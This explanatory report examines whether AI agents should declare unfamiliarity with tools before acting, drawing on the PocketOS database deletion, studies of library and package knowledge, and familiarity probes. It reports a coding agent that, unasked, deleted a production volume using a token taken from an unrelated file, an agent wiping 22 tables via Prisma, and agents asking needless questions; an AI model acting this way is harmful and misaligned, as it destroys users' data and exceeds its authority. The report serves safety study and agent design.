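# Should AI Agents Declare Unfamiliarity with Tools and Environments Before Acting?

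## What counts as unfamiliar, and what a declaration is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before making the next call, until it has completed a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents as systems that break goals into plans, call outside software, retrieve documents, keep a memory and carry out long sequences of steps, in which an early error can spread through all the later ones. Companies now give agents access to code, databases, mail and payments. An agent will eventually encounter unfamiliar software, or software it is familiar with only in an older form. One proposal is that the agent should make a declaration before it acts, which is a recorded statement that a named tool or environment is unfamiliar, and in what respect.

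### One tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a dentist's appointment in her calendar for Tuesday at three. The model cannot reach the calendar by itself, so it relies on ordinary software called the harness. The harness sends the model her request and a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, such as `create_event`, a sentence on what it does, and its arguments, in this case a title, start time and end time. The model writes a short structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The harness checks whether this agent may use the tool, sends the request to the calendar service and passes the reply back to the model. The model then either makes another call or tells the user that the appointment is in place. The environment is everything in which the call takes effect, including the calendar account, its time zone setting, the people who share it and the rules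 on who gets notified.

Very little of that environment appears in the tool definition. Three o'clock may mean the time in the user's city or in Greenwich, and adding an entry to a shared calendar may send a message to forty colleagues. A model can fill in every argument correctly and still not reliably know either of these things. An agent is unfamiliar with a tool or environment when it does not reliably know how that tool or environment behaves, however easy the task is.

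### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. He used Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept his data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane described how the agent ran into a credential mismatch on a Friday afternoon in April 2026. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that the caller has permission, and it found one in a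 file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and Railway's servers carried it out immediately. The volume held the live production database. Deleting it also deleted the backups that PocketOS kept through Railway, consistent with a warning on Railway's *Backups* page that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

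The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though press reports differ on the date. Crane's post, written on Saturday 25 April, placed the deletion on the previous afternoon and called 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gave "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

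When Crane published, he did not know whether the data could be recovered, but Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that a support engineer had believed someone was already working on the ticket, which accounted for much of the earlier wait. By 27 April Crane had announced the recovery, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described as apparently complete.

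Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they failed to stop this one. He judged Railway's failings arguably worse because they were architectural: a deletion call with no confirmation step, tokens with no limits on what they could do, and backups that were deleted along with the original. He left the model's share of responsibility for a later article. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully privileged token on an old endpoint. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab corrected Crane on the tokens, pointing out that narrower ones did exist. He granted, though, that the company's set-up flow did not make the right choice obvious. He also conceded Crane's point about deletion, since a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours,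 while deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given both routes the same delay.

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost data because of the same discrepancy. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume with `volumeDelete` and asked for it to be restored. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

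Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The agent wrote this on request, after it had seen the outcome, so the reply does not show what the model had represented before the call, although headlines treated it as a confession and it became the most famous part of the story. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such a statement reflects patterns in text rather than an understanding of consequences, and Futurism remarked that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. The agent could have written the same apology whether it had held a confident but false belief about Railway's volumes or no belief at all.

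Even without the apology, we can establish that the answer was available. A copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from ten days before the deletion describes a volume as having instances in specific environments, gives queries for listing volumes and inspecting their instances, and states that deletion is permanent. Reading that page and running one harmless query would probably have been enough to find the answer.

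### Unfamiliarity, difficulty, ambiguity and danger

The PocketOS call was a single line and the agent formed it correctly, so a difficulty score would not have flagged it. Discussions of when an agent should hold back tend to confuse four properties, and a rule aimed at one will miss the others. Unfamiliarity is the agent's lack of knowledge about the tool or environment. Difficulty is how likely the agent is to fail even when it has that knowledge. A request is ambiguous when it has more than one reading, and usually only the person who made it can say which is right. Danger is how much harm the action does if it goes wrong, and whether anyone can undo it.

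| Present | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity alone | Listing the files in a test folder with a company's in-house command that no public text describes |
| Difficulty alone | Finding a rare timing fault in a program, with a language and tools that the agent knows well |
| Ambiguity alone | "Rename the report", in a folder that holds two reports |
| Danger alone | Deleting the only copy of a dataset with a well-known command, on a clear instruction |
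| Unfamiliarity and danger | Deleting a storage volume without knowing whether production uses it, as at PocketOS |
| Ambiguity and danger | "Cancel Anna's booking", with two Annas and no way to reinstate a booking |
| Unfamiliarity and difficulty | Finding a timing fault in a program that runs on an undocumented in-house database |
| All four | "Clean up the old servers" on an in-house platform where live services depend on some of them in ways nobody wrote down |

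Researchers can make an environment unfamiliar to an agent without changing the agent's goal. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) starts from runs in which an agent completed a command-line task, identifies an assumption about the environment that the successful run relied on, and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The instruction and the criterion for success stay the same, and the task can still be solved. This may not fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, since the remaining solution may take more steps than the one the change removed. It is still the closest thing in this literature to an experiment on unfamiliarity alone.

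Older work on abstention, the withholding of an answer or action, divides the cases differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), examines abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. These correspond only roughly to ambiguity, knowledge and danger. The model perspective can cover both what a model does not know and what it cannot do. The human values perspective suits requests that nobody should fulfil, whereas a request to delete a volume is proper but does damage when the agent deletes the wrong one.

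Some evidence suggests that the differences exist inside models as well as in the surveys. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for an internal direction for each of the same three perspectives, meaning a pattern in the model's activations that researchers can adjust to make the model abstain more or less. It found one for each, and the three overlapped only in part. The experiment covered two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both much smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. If the result holds for larger models, training a model to refuse harmful requests would not by itself teach it to hold back from using unfamiliar tools.

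Unfamiliarity can also hide danger. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* listing describes a July 2026 case in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 was repairing the layout of a live database for a developer who had given it production access. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests that it only makes a comparison. The command uses a "shadow database", a scratch area that, according to Prisma, the software wipes without a prompt at the start of every run. The agent had supplied the production database's address as the shadow database, so the command wiped all 22 tables. Nobody has established whether the model lacked this information about shadow databases or had it and failed to apply it. Either way, a reviewer who sorted commands by how dangerous they sound would have allowed this one.

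### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

What counts as unfamiliar depends on the agent. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty "an agent-specific concept" and scores a new item by its distance from the nearest class the agent has already learned. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) also distinguishes whether a state of the world is novel from whether the agent has identified it as novel. Whether it is novel depends on how dissimilar it is to the states the agent has experienced, which are recorded outside the agent, regardless of what it remembers. Whether the agent has identified it as novel depends on whether the agent's internal state belongs to a set of states that go with judging the world to be new. That set may be empty, in which case the agent can meet any number of new things without registering any of them. To declare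 unfamiliarity, an agent must also report what it has registered.

However, a rule for agents has to be based on reliable knowledge rather than experience, because the two can differ. A model may be wrong about one option of a tool that appeared thousands of times in its training text, while another model may know enough about a tool that is new to it after reading half a page of documentation. The gap in knowledge can arise in three ways.

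A tool may be unfamiliar because the model saw little or nothing about it in training. Examples include software a company wrote for its own use, tools released after the developer finished collecting the model's training text, and obscure public tools. The model then has only the tool definition and whatever it can infer from the names in it. If good documentation exists, it supplies the missing information.

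A tool may be well known in general but new to the agent in a particular deployment. A model can know Railway's API well and still not know which of a customer's volumes serves production, or what the token in a particular file gives access to. Those facts aren't public, so the agent has to inspect the installation or ask someone who runs it. The PocketOS case seems to have involved both this kind of unfamiliarity and gaps in general knowledge, since Railway's documentation covered how deletions behave but not what this volume held. Abdelwahab observed that an agent often misunderstands the difference between production and staging, whereas a human operator knows they differ even if the interface treats them alike.

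A tool may also have changed since the agent last used it or learned about it. Two examples come from Railway's interface, both involving people rather than agents. In the forum thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a developer said his software relied on an older behaviour, where creating a volume without naming an environment placed it in all of them. After a change, the same call created only what a Railway employee called "the volume concept", with no instance anywhere. The second example arose after a 48-hour delay was added to deletions because of the PocketOS incident. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw deleted volumes still in the list, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating the call. Each call had correctly returned a success message, but the message didn't mention the delay. This kind of unfamiliarity is the hardest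 of the three for an agent to notice in itself, because its knowledge was once correct and nothing marks it as out of date.

### What a declaration would contain

A usable declaration names four things: the tool or environment, the property that is unknown, a way to check it, and the planned action that depends on the answer. "I am not fully sure how this works" is of little use because it names nothing a person or program could act on. For the PocketOS case, a declaration using only what the agent could have had before the call might have read as follows.

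> *Tool:* the `volumeDelete` operation in Railway's API. *Unknown:* whether this volume serves only staging or production too, whether anyone can undo a deletion, and whether the backups survive it. *Check:* look up the volume's instances and their environments, which changes nothing, and read Railway's pages on deleting volumes and on backups. If doubt remains, ask the owner. *Depends on this:* deleting the volume to fix the credential mismatch in staging.

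In a declaration, the tool's name lets the harness apply a rule to the right calls. Specifying the unknown property shows whether the gap matters, since an agent can use a tool safely without knowing its rate limits. The proposed check often takes less effort than an interruption. Stating the dependent action shows the reader what is at stake, and at PocketOS it would have revealed a deletion that nobody had requested. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that an agent requesting approval should state exactly what it is about to do and what will change, so that the user authorises something concrete instead of clicking through a vague warning. A declaration would not have prevented everything that went wrong at PocketOS, because an agent that knows a tool perfectly can still exceed its authority by taking a token from an unrelated file.

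The declaration also has to come before the action. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes between agents that ask and wait when information is missing, agents that proceed but flag their assumptions, and agents that proceed and treat their assumptions as established. Flagging an assumption may be enough when the task is reversible, but the flag can come too late when it isn't. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found this in an experiment where more than one record matched the user's request. In one group of runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match in 63% of them, but did so in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

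A label also changes nothing unless the agent acts on it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn an engineer's brief into a computed design for a part, and had them tag every item they assumed. When free to ask questions, the agents asked 45 on tasks where the brief already stated everything. When the researchers limited questions to the tagged items, these needless questions stopped, but three correct outcomes were also lost because the agents did not ask about items they had tagged as assumed. The gaps in that study were missing design data, not unfamiliar tools, but in either case an agent can record a gap accurately and then proceed without filling it.

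### Three positions

Supporters of requiring a declaration argue that the harness cannot detect whether an agent understands what it is doing. The server receives the same deletion command whether the agent understands the storage system or is guessing. If the agent can tell the difference, its declaration lets the harness or a supervisor add checks where they are needed and leave the rest of the work alone. The declaration also creates a record before the outcome is known, which is more useful to an investigator than an apology written afterwards. However, this depends on the agent noticing that it is unfamiliar with the system, and an agent with a confident false belief will not notice. Too many declarations also do harm, because people stop reading them.

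A second approach would require agents to check but not to declare unfamiliarity. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether information the agent gathered beforehand supports each consequential action. Suppose refunding a charge requires evidence that the charge is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. The evidence must concern that specific charge, so a matching amount on a different charge does not count. A refund can be permitted and go through but still fail this test. The test relies on calls and results, which anyone can inspect, rather than on what the model says about its own knowledge. In the PocketOS case, it would have required an earlier result showing that the volume was tied only to staging, however confident the agent was. The drawback is that someone who knows the tool well must specify what counts as sufficient evidence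 for each action. Agents must also repeat their look-ups even when they know the tool and environment thoroughly.

The remaining position is to restrict dangerous actions regardless of what the agent says or checks. *Never the Number* (2026) states the principle that a component that can fabricate may influence which action is proposed, but never which action is executed. Crane similarly called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and for enforcement in the interface and the token system instead of in instructions to the model. Software makers can also remove the hazard. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that the next version of Prisma has no shadow database to wipe. Such limits hold even when the agent is wrong about everything, but someone has to recognise the dangerous action beforehand, and `prisma migrate diff`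 did not look dangerous. The limits also do not prevent the many smaller errors that an agent makes with unfamiliar tools within its permissions.

An organisation can adopt all three at once, and the drawbacks of each are a reason to combine them. Their advocates disagree about whether the agent's own statement provides information that the harness could not get more reliably without it. That is an empirical question about how often models recognise that they do not know a tool, and the answer may well differ between a tool that is missing from training, one that is new to the deployment and one that has changed.

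## Finding out in advance which tools a model does not know

To judge how often an agent notices that a tool is unfamiliar, a developer must first find out which tools the agent does not know, without asking it. The developer can do this before deployment by having the model use each tool and checking the result. The harness can then apply a rule to those tools even when the agent does not recognize them as unfamiliar.

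### Testing with and without documentation

The developer first lists every function the agent can call and the installed version of the software. The developer then compares each function's release date with the model's training cutoff, the date after which no training text was collected. A function released after the cutoff is almost certainly unfamiliar to the model.

A release date before the model's training cutoff proves much less than one after it, because the model may still not know the tool. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,670 coding tasks that the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed three times out of three without documentation. About 30% relied on functions that already existed in their current form when the model came out, though some of those functions may have appeared after its training cutoff, which usually falls months before release. *Understanding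 and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in GPT-5.2, whose self-reported cutoff was August 2025. The model was asked for a program using LangChain, a fast-changing library for building applications on language models. Three of the lines that load parts of the library did not work with the current version, mostly because they gave outdated locations for components that still exist. A model trained after a change has usually also been trained on years of text written before it, which may explain such errors.

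Dates therefore only help the developer choose which tools to test first. To test whether a model knows a function, the developer writes a small task that requires it and asks the model for the code, without documentation or a search tool. The developer runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm, and then repeats the task with the documentation in the prompt. Suppose an accounting department has an in-house function, `close_period`, that expects a quarter such as `2026-Q1`. Without documentation, the model passes a month and the call fails. Given half a page of documentation, it passes the quarter and the call works, so the first attempt failed because the model didn't know the format, not because the task was hard.

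| Without documentation | With documentation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The function is familiar |
| Fails | Succeeds | The function is unfamiliar, and the documentation fills the gap |
| Fails | Fails | The task is too difficult for this model, or the documentation is poor |
| Succeeds | Fails | The documentation is wrong, out of date or distracting |

A model that fails a task both with and without documentation may still be unfamiliar with the tool, since it can lack the knowledge and also be unable to apply it once supplied. If a stronger model succeeds at the same task with the same documentation, the documentation was sufficient and the task was too difficult for the weaker model.

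For any function that changes or deletes something, the model should also predict what the call will change, and the developer should compare that prediction with the result in the sandbox. A test that looked only for errors would have listed Railway's `volumeDelete` as familiar, because the call at PocketOS went through. The test does not cover facts about one customer's installation, such as which of Crane's volumes served production.

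### Which documentation fills the gap

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 21 Python libraries. For nearly all of them, they installed the last version released by 1 December 2023 and the newest one, then used a program to compare them. A language model then wrote tasks for functions that were new or whose arguments had changed. The researchers kept a task for a given model only if that model failed it in all three attempts without documentation and GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, solved it at least once in three attempts with documentation. Scores without documentation are near zero because the tasks were selected this way. The experiment measures how much of the lost performance each kind of documentation restores.

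| Documentation given to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Prose description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

The model still failed more than half the tasks when given only each function's name and parameters, which is roughly what an ordinary tool definition contains. The study tested library functions inside Python programs, so the comparison with agents is loose. All six models in the study, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, did better with examples than with names and parameters.

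Examples alone were not enough for functions with changed arguments, because an example may never use the argument that changed. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the score for these functions from 61.2% to 71.4%, but made almost no difference for new functions (68.5% to 69.1%).

With complete documentation, the model still failed 28.6% of tasks that GPT-5-mini had shown to be solvable. Some of these failures reflect difficulty in this report's sense, and others come from the scoring, which fails a program that reaches the same result as the reference solution but doesn't call the chosen function in the same way.

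These scores also come from tests where the right documentation was already in the prompt. When a search program instead picked the five best-matching passages from a shared collection, the score with all four kinds of documentation fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Some of the loss remained even on tasks where the search had found the right function. A developer who tests with hand-picked documentation will therefore overestimate how well an agent performs when it has to find its own.

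### A stored profile for each model

The results can be kept as a profile that the harness consults whenever the agent starts a task. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, built such profiles for pandapower, a Python library for simulating electricity grids. They tested all 275 of its documented functions and classes at four levels. Recognition is picking a real name out of a list with fabricated ones. Recall is producing the function's full name and required arguments. Comprehension is answering multiple-choice questions about what it does, and application is writing a short program that calls it and runs. Each level gives a score between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of the shortfalls gives the risk for that function:

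risk = 0.20 × (1 − recognition) + 0.25 × (1 − recall) + 0.20 × (1 − comprehension) + 0.35 × (1 − application)

A function with scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 0 has a risk of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.50. This model can explain the function perfectly but cannot use it, which was a common pattern. Of the nine open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters, eight scored above 0.90 on comprehension, but none reached 0.50 on application. Asking a model what a function does is therefore a poor test of whether it can call the function.

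When a request arrives, a separate program estimates which functions it needs. The system uses that estimate and the profile to choose what to put in the prompt: a name, a list of arguments, a fuller description or an example. Across ten open-weight models, the share of grid-analysis tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 5.8% to 36.7%. With ordinary document search, it was 11% to 12%. Including every kind of documentation for the functions the program had picked raised it to 38.1%, but made the prompts more than twice as long.

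Most of this gain seems to have come from working out which functions the request needed, not from the profile. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the profile with the assumption that the model knew nothing about any function, and leaving everything else the same. On the three models they checked, average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The profile was still useful for diagnosis, because average recall scores closely tracked first-attempt accuracy across the ten models (rank correlation 0.93).

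A profile can also mislead. On OpenDSS, a simulator for local distribution networks, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly reproduced 72 of 76 names when tested on each separately. The system therefore left out most of the documentation on names. The model then wrote 18 full programs for controlling equipment, and 17 failed because they used names that do not exist, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`. With broad document search, six failed for this reason. After the researchers gave names and arguments priority regardless of the profile, all 18 programs ran. Recalling a name on request is evidently easier than producing it within a longer program, so the test tasks should resemble the agent's real work.

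An agent can misuse a tool and still return the correct answer. Wu and colleagues had power engineers audit programs that had returned the right number, and estimated that nearly one in five had not performed the requested analysis. Some had used the wrong network or read from the wrong table.

### When the model misuses documentation it has seen

When a model still fails with documentation, the cause may be less the documentation than the model's ability to apply it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To See is Not to Master*. They were interested in private, in-house libraries, and used two public libraries first released in 2024 as stand-ins, with models that had probably not seen the versions tested. They put the specifications of every required function into the prompt, so a failed search could not be the cause.

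The benefit varied widely. On tasks for numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 35.9% to 44.2%. On tasks for ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 23.4% to 52.6%. These specifications listed arguments and described behaviour but contained no usage examples, which helped most in NovelAPIBench. The tasks required between four and seven functions on average, while NovelAPIBench tested one at a time. Both differences probably lowered the scores.

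With documentation, calls to functions that do not exist fell from 26.3% of ndonnx calls to 1.6%, averaged over three small models, but the models still used fewer than half of the functions each task required. One model had the specifications of a multiplication function that needs at least one input in the library's own array format and of the function that converts to that format. It skipped the conversion, and the program crashed. A developer who counted only invented calls would have concluded that the problem was solved, even though the models were still poor at combining real functions.

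Adding documentation to every prompt as a precaution can also make a model perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues let a search program insert numba-cuda documentation into ordinary programming exercises that did not need it, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score dropped from 85.4% to 59.0%. In one failed exercise, another model tried to use the graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were lowercase. This documentation was irrelevant to the task, so the result may not apply to documentation the model already knows, but it supports Wu and colleagues' emphasis on working out what the request needs.

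Another option is to train the model on the library. Zhang and colleagues had each model write practice problems from the specifications, discarded those that failed automatic checks, and trained it on the rest. Without documentation in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the ndonnx tasks rose from 23.4% to 48.0%. Such training has to cover the library itself. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on other functions, it became better at using documentation for new ones but still solved at most 2.3% of the tasks without documentation.

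### Invented package names

A model that lacks a fact about a tool often makes up a plausible one. These errors are easy to count when they involve packages, the bundles of code that programmers install by name, because anyone can look up a name in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers. The share of package mentions that were nonexistent ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. On the same questions, commercial models from 2023 and 2024 had averaged 5.2% and open-weight models 21.7%, with the best model at 3.59%. The open-weight model in the newer group did about as well as the commercial ones, but the lowest rate had hardly changed.

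An install command for an invented package looks exactly like one for a real package, so the reader cannot tell from it that the model was guessing. Churilov counted names and did not measure confidence, so the models' activations may have contained some sign of doubt that did not appear in the text. Some older evidence supports this. According to Socket, a software security company, the study that produced the earlier figures also tested whether models could judge package names they had just generated. GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek identified the invented ones with over 75% accuracy. At least some models, then, could recognise an invented name when asked but had not used that ability while writing.

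Asking the model whether a name is real would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 names are invented, and the model correctly identifies 75% of the invented names and 75% of the real ones. It would catch about 38 invented names but wrongly flag about 238 real ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. Looking the name up in the registry takes less work and is more accurate.

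How often a model guesses also depends heavily on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented packages on 0 to 10% of routine prompts and on 40 to 73% of prompts designed to elicit invented packages. A familiarity test made up only of routine tasks will miss much of this guessing. Access to documentation reduces the guessing but doesn't eliminate it. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval cut the average rate of invented packages for Python across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%.

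The counts are easy to get wrong. That 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the researchers had treated modules that come with Python as missing packages. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth when he checked the live registries and stopped counting correct import names as errors when they differed from the package name. For example, programmers import `cv2` but install it as `opencv-python`. A developer who makes the same mistakes will list familiar tools as unfamiliar, and the agent will waste time looking them up.

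A model may have guessed a package name even if the package exists. Attackers sometimes register names that models tend to invent and fill the packages with malicious code, a practice called slopsquatting. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. A successful installation is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the package, and the developer should attempt the installation only in a sandbox.

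Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a model knows a tool. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) reports that 43% of invented names appeared consistently across repeated prompts. Repeating a prompt is informative only if the developer checks each answer against the real tool.

### How many attempts to make

Suppose an agent will have access to 40 functions. The developer tests the model on each one five times without documentation and counts a function as known if at least four attempts succeed. If the model gets a function right half the time, all 32 possible sequences of successes and failures are equally likely. Five of them contain exactly four successes and one contains five, so the function passes by luck with probability 6/32, or 18.75%. If 16 of the 40 functions are like this, an average of three will be counted as known.

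In general, if the true success rate is *p* and the developer makes *n* attempts, the probability of at least *m* successes is

P(at least *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Keeping the requirement at 80% and making more attempts reduces both kinds of error.

| Attempts per function | Successes required | A 50% function passes | A 90% function fails | Runs for 40 functions |
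|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.75% | 8.1% | 200 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 400 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 800 |

Repeating the test with documentation doubles the number of runs. Fewer runs are needed if only the functions that passed the first round get a second round of five, again with at least four successes required. A function the model gets right 50% of the time then passes both rounds 3.5% of the time, but one it gets right 90% of the time now fails about 16% of the time. The stricter test is often worth using because wrongly listing a function as unfamiliar only causes an unnecessary look-up, while wrongly listing it as known lets the agent guess.

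The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the developer sets the model to choose the most likely next word every time, five attempts at the same task amount to one. The tasks should therefore differ in wording and in what they require of the function. Wu and colleagues used that deterministic setting and wrote one application test per function, so their scores are more reliable as averages over many functions than as measures of any single function. More attempts also don't fix a test that is easier than the job, which was the problem on OpenDSS.

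Testing one model is a poor guide to which tools another knows. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same developer, but fewer than 18% of the package names that either invented in Churilov's experiment were invented by both. Larger models do not always know a tool better. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.425 on applying pandapower functions, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.200. A provider can also replace a model without changing the name that customers use. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 under the name `deepseek-chat`, and during the same period the service returned an identifier for a different model, V4 Flash.

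A new version of the software can make a profile out of date even if the model stays the same. Of the 856 functions in Liu and colleagues' main test, 168 had already existed under the same name but with different arguments. The developer should record the exact model and software versions with each profile and rerun the tests when either changes. Until the new results are in, the harness can treat the affected functions as unfamiliar. Unannounced changes need a separate check while the agent is working.

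## Reading familiarity from inside the model

The tests in the previous section cover only the tools a developer thought to test. An agent may encounter others, so a check that needs no prepared task would be useful. A language model processes text by computing thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. If these numbers differ between familiar and unfamiliar things, the harness could use them to check whether a tool is familiar before the agent acts, without questioning the agent. Only AI developers and companies that host open-weight models themselves can do this, because customers who use a model through an API cannot see its activations.

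Researchers have made such readings work for the names of people, places, films and songs. Nobody appears to have tried them on tools.

### How a familiarity probe works

A familiarity probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model has information about the subject of a question. To build one, a researcher collects well-known and invented names and puts each into the same question, such as "Who is Adam Małysz? Answer in one sentence." The researcher then records the activations at the question's last token (a short piece of text that the model processes as one unit), before the model generates an answer.

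*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for reading activations at the last token before the answer. Activations at each token can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole question. The model also computes the first word of its answer directly from the final layer there. And because no answer exists yet, what the model knows is not confounded with what it has started to assert. Each of the 784 questions in that experiment produced 29 lists of 2,048 numbers.

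The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(known) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h* values are the activations, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A name with activations 1.5 and 0.5 has *z* = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A name with activations 0.2 and 1 has *z* = −1.1, which gives 0.25.

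A probe that uses thousands of activations but is trained on only a few hundred names can fit those names almost perfectly and still be useless on others. Researchers therefore split the names into, say, five groups, train the probe on four and score the fifth. They repeat this with each group held out in turn, so that every name is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it.

They usually summarise the scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Suppose three known names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two invented ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The known name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a known and an invented name (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

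The AUROC is 0.83 whatever the threshold, so it does not determine the score at which the harness should act. If the harness treats every score below 0.5 as unfamiliar, it catches one of the two invented names and wrongly flags one known name. Raising the threshold to 0.7 catches both invented names with the same single false alarm.

### Entity recognition in Gemma and Claude

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four types of name, some features were active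 almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. An unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Obscurity and misspelling could explain some of this, so the researchers also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoff. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model refuse nearly every question, including questions about famous players. The model could evidently act on recognition, but when asked directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards yes.

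Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an active circuit leads the model to decline for lack of information. A question about Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses that circuit and lets the model answer. The circuit stays active when the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess.

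The mechanism also fails without interference. Claude sometimes recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the recognition alone can suppress the refusal, so Claude makes something up. An agent that recognises a tool's name but doesn't know its behaviour might go wrong in the same way.

### Degrees of familiarity

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested this on four Polish models and got AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. But most real tools fall somewhere between famous and nonexistent, so a useful probe would have to detect intermediate degrees of familiarity.

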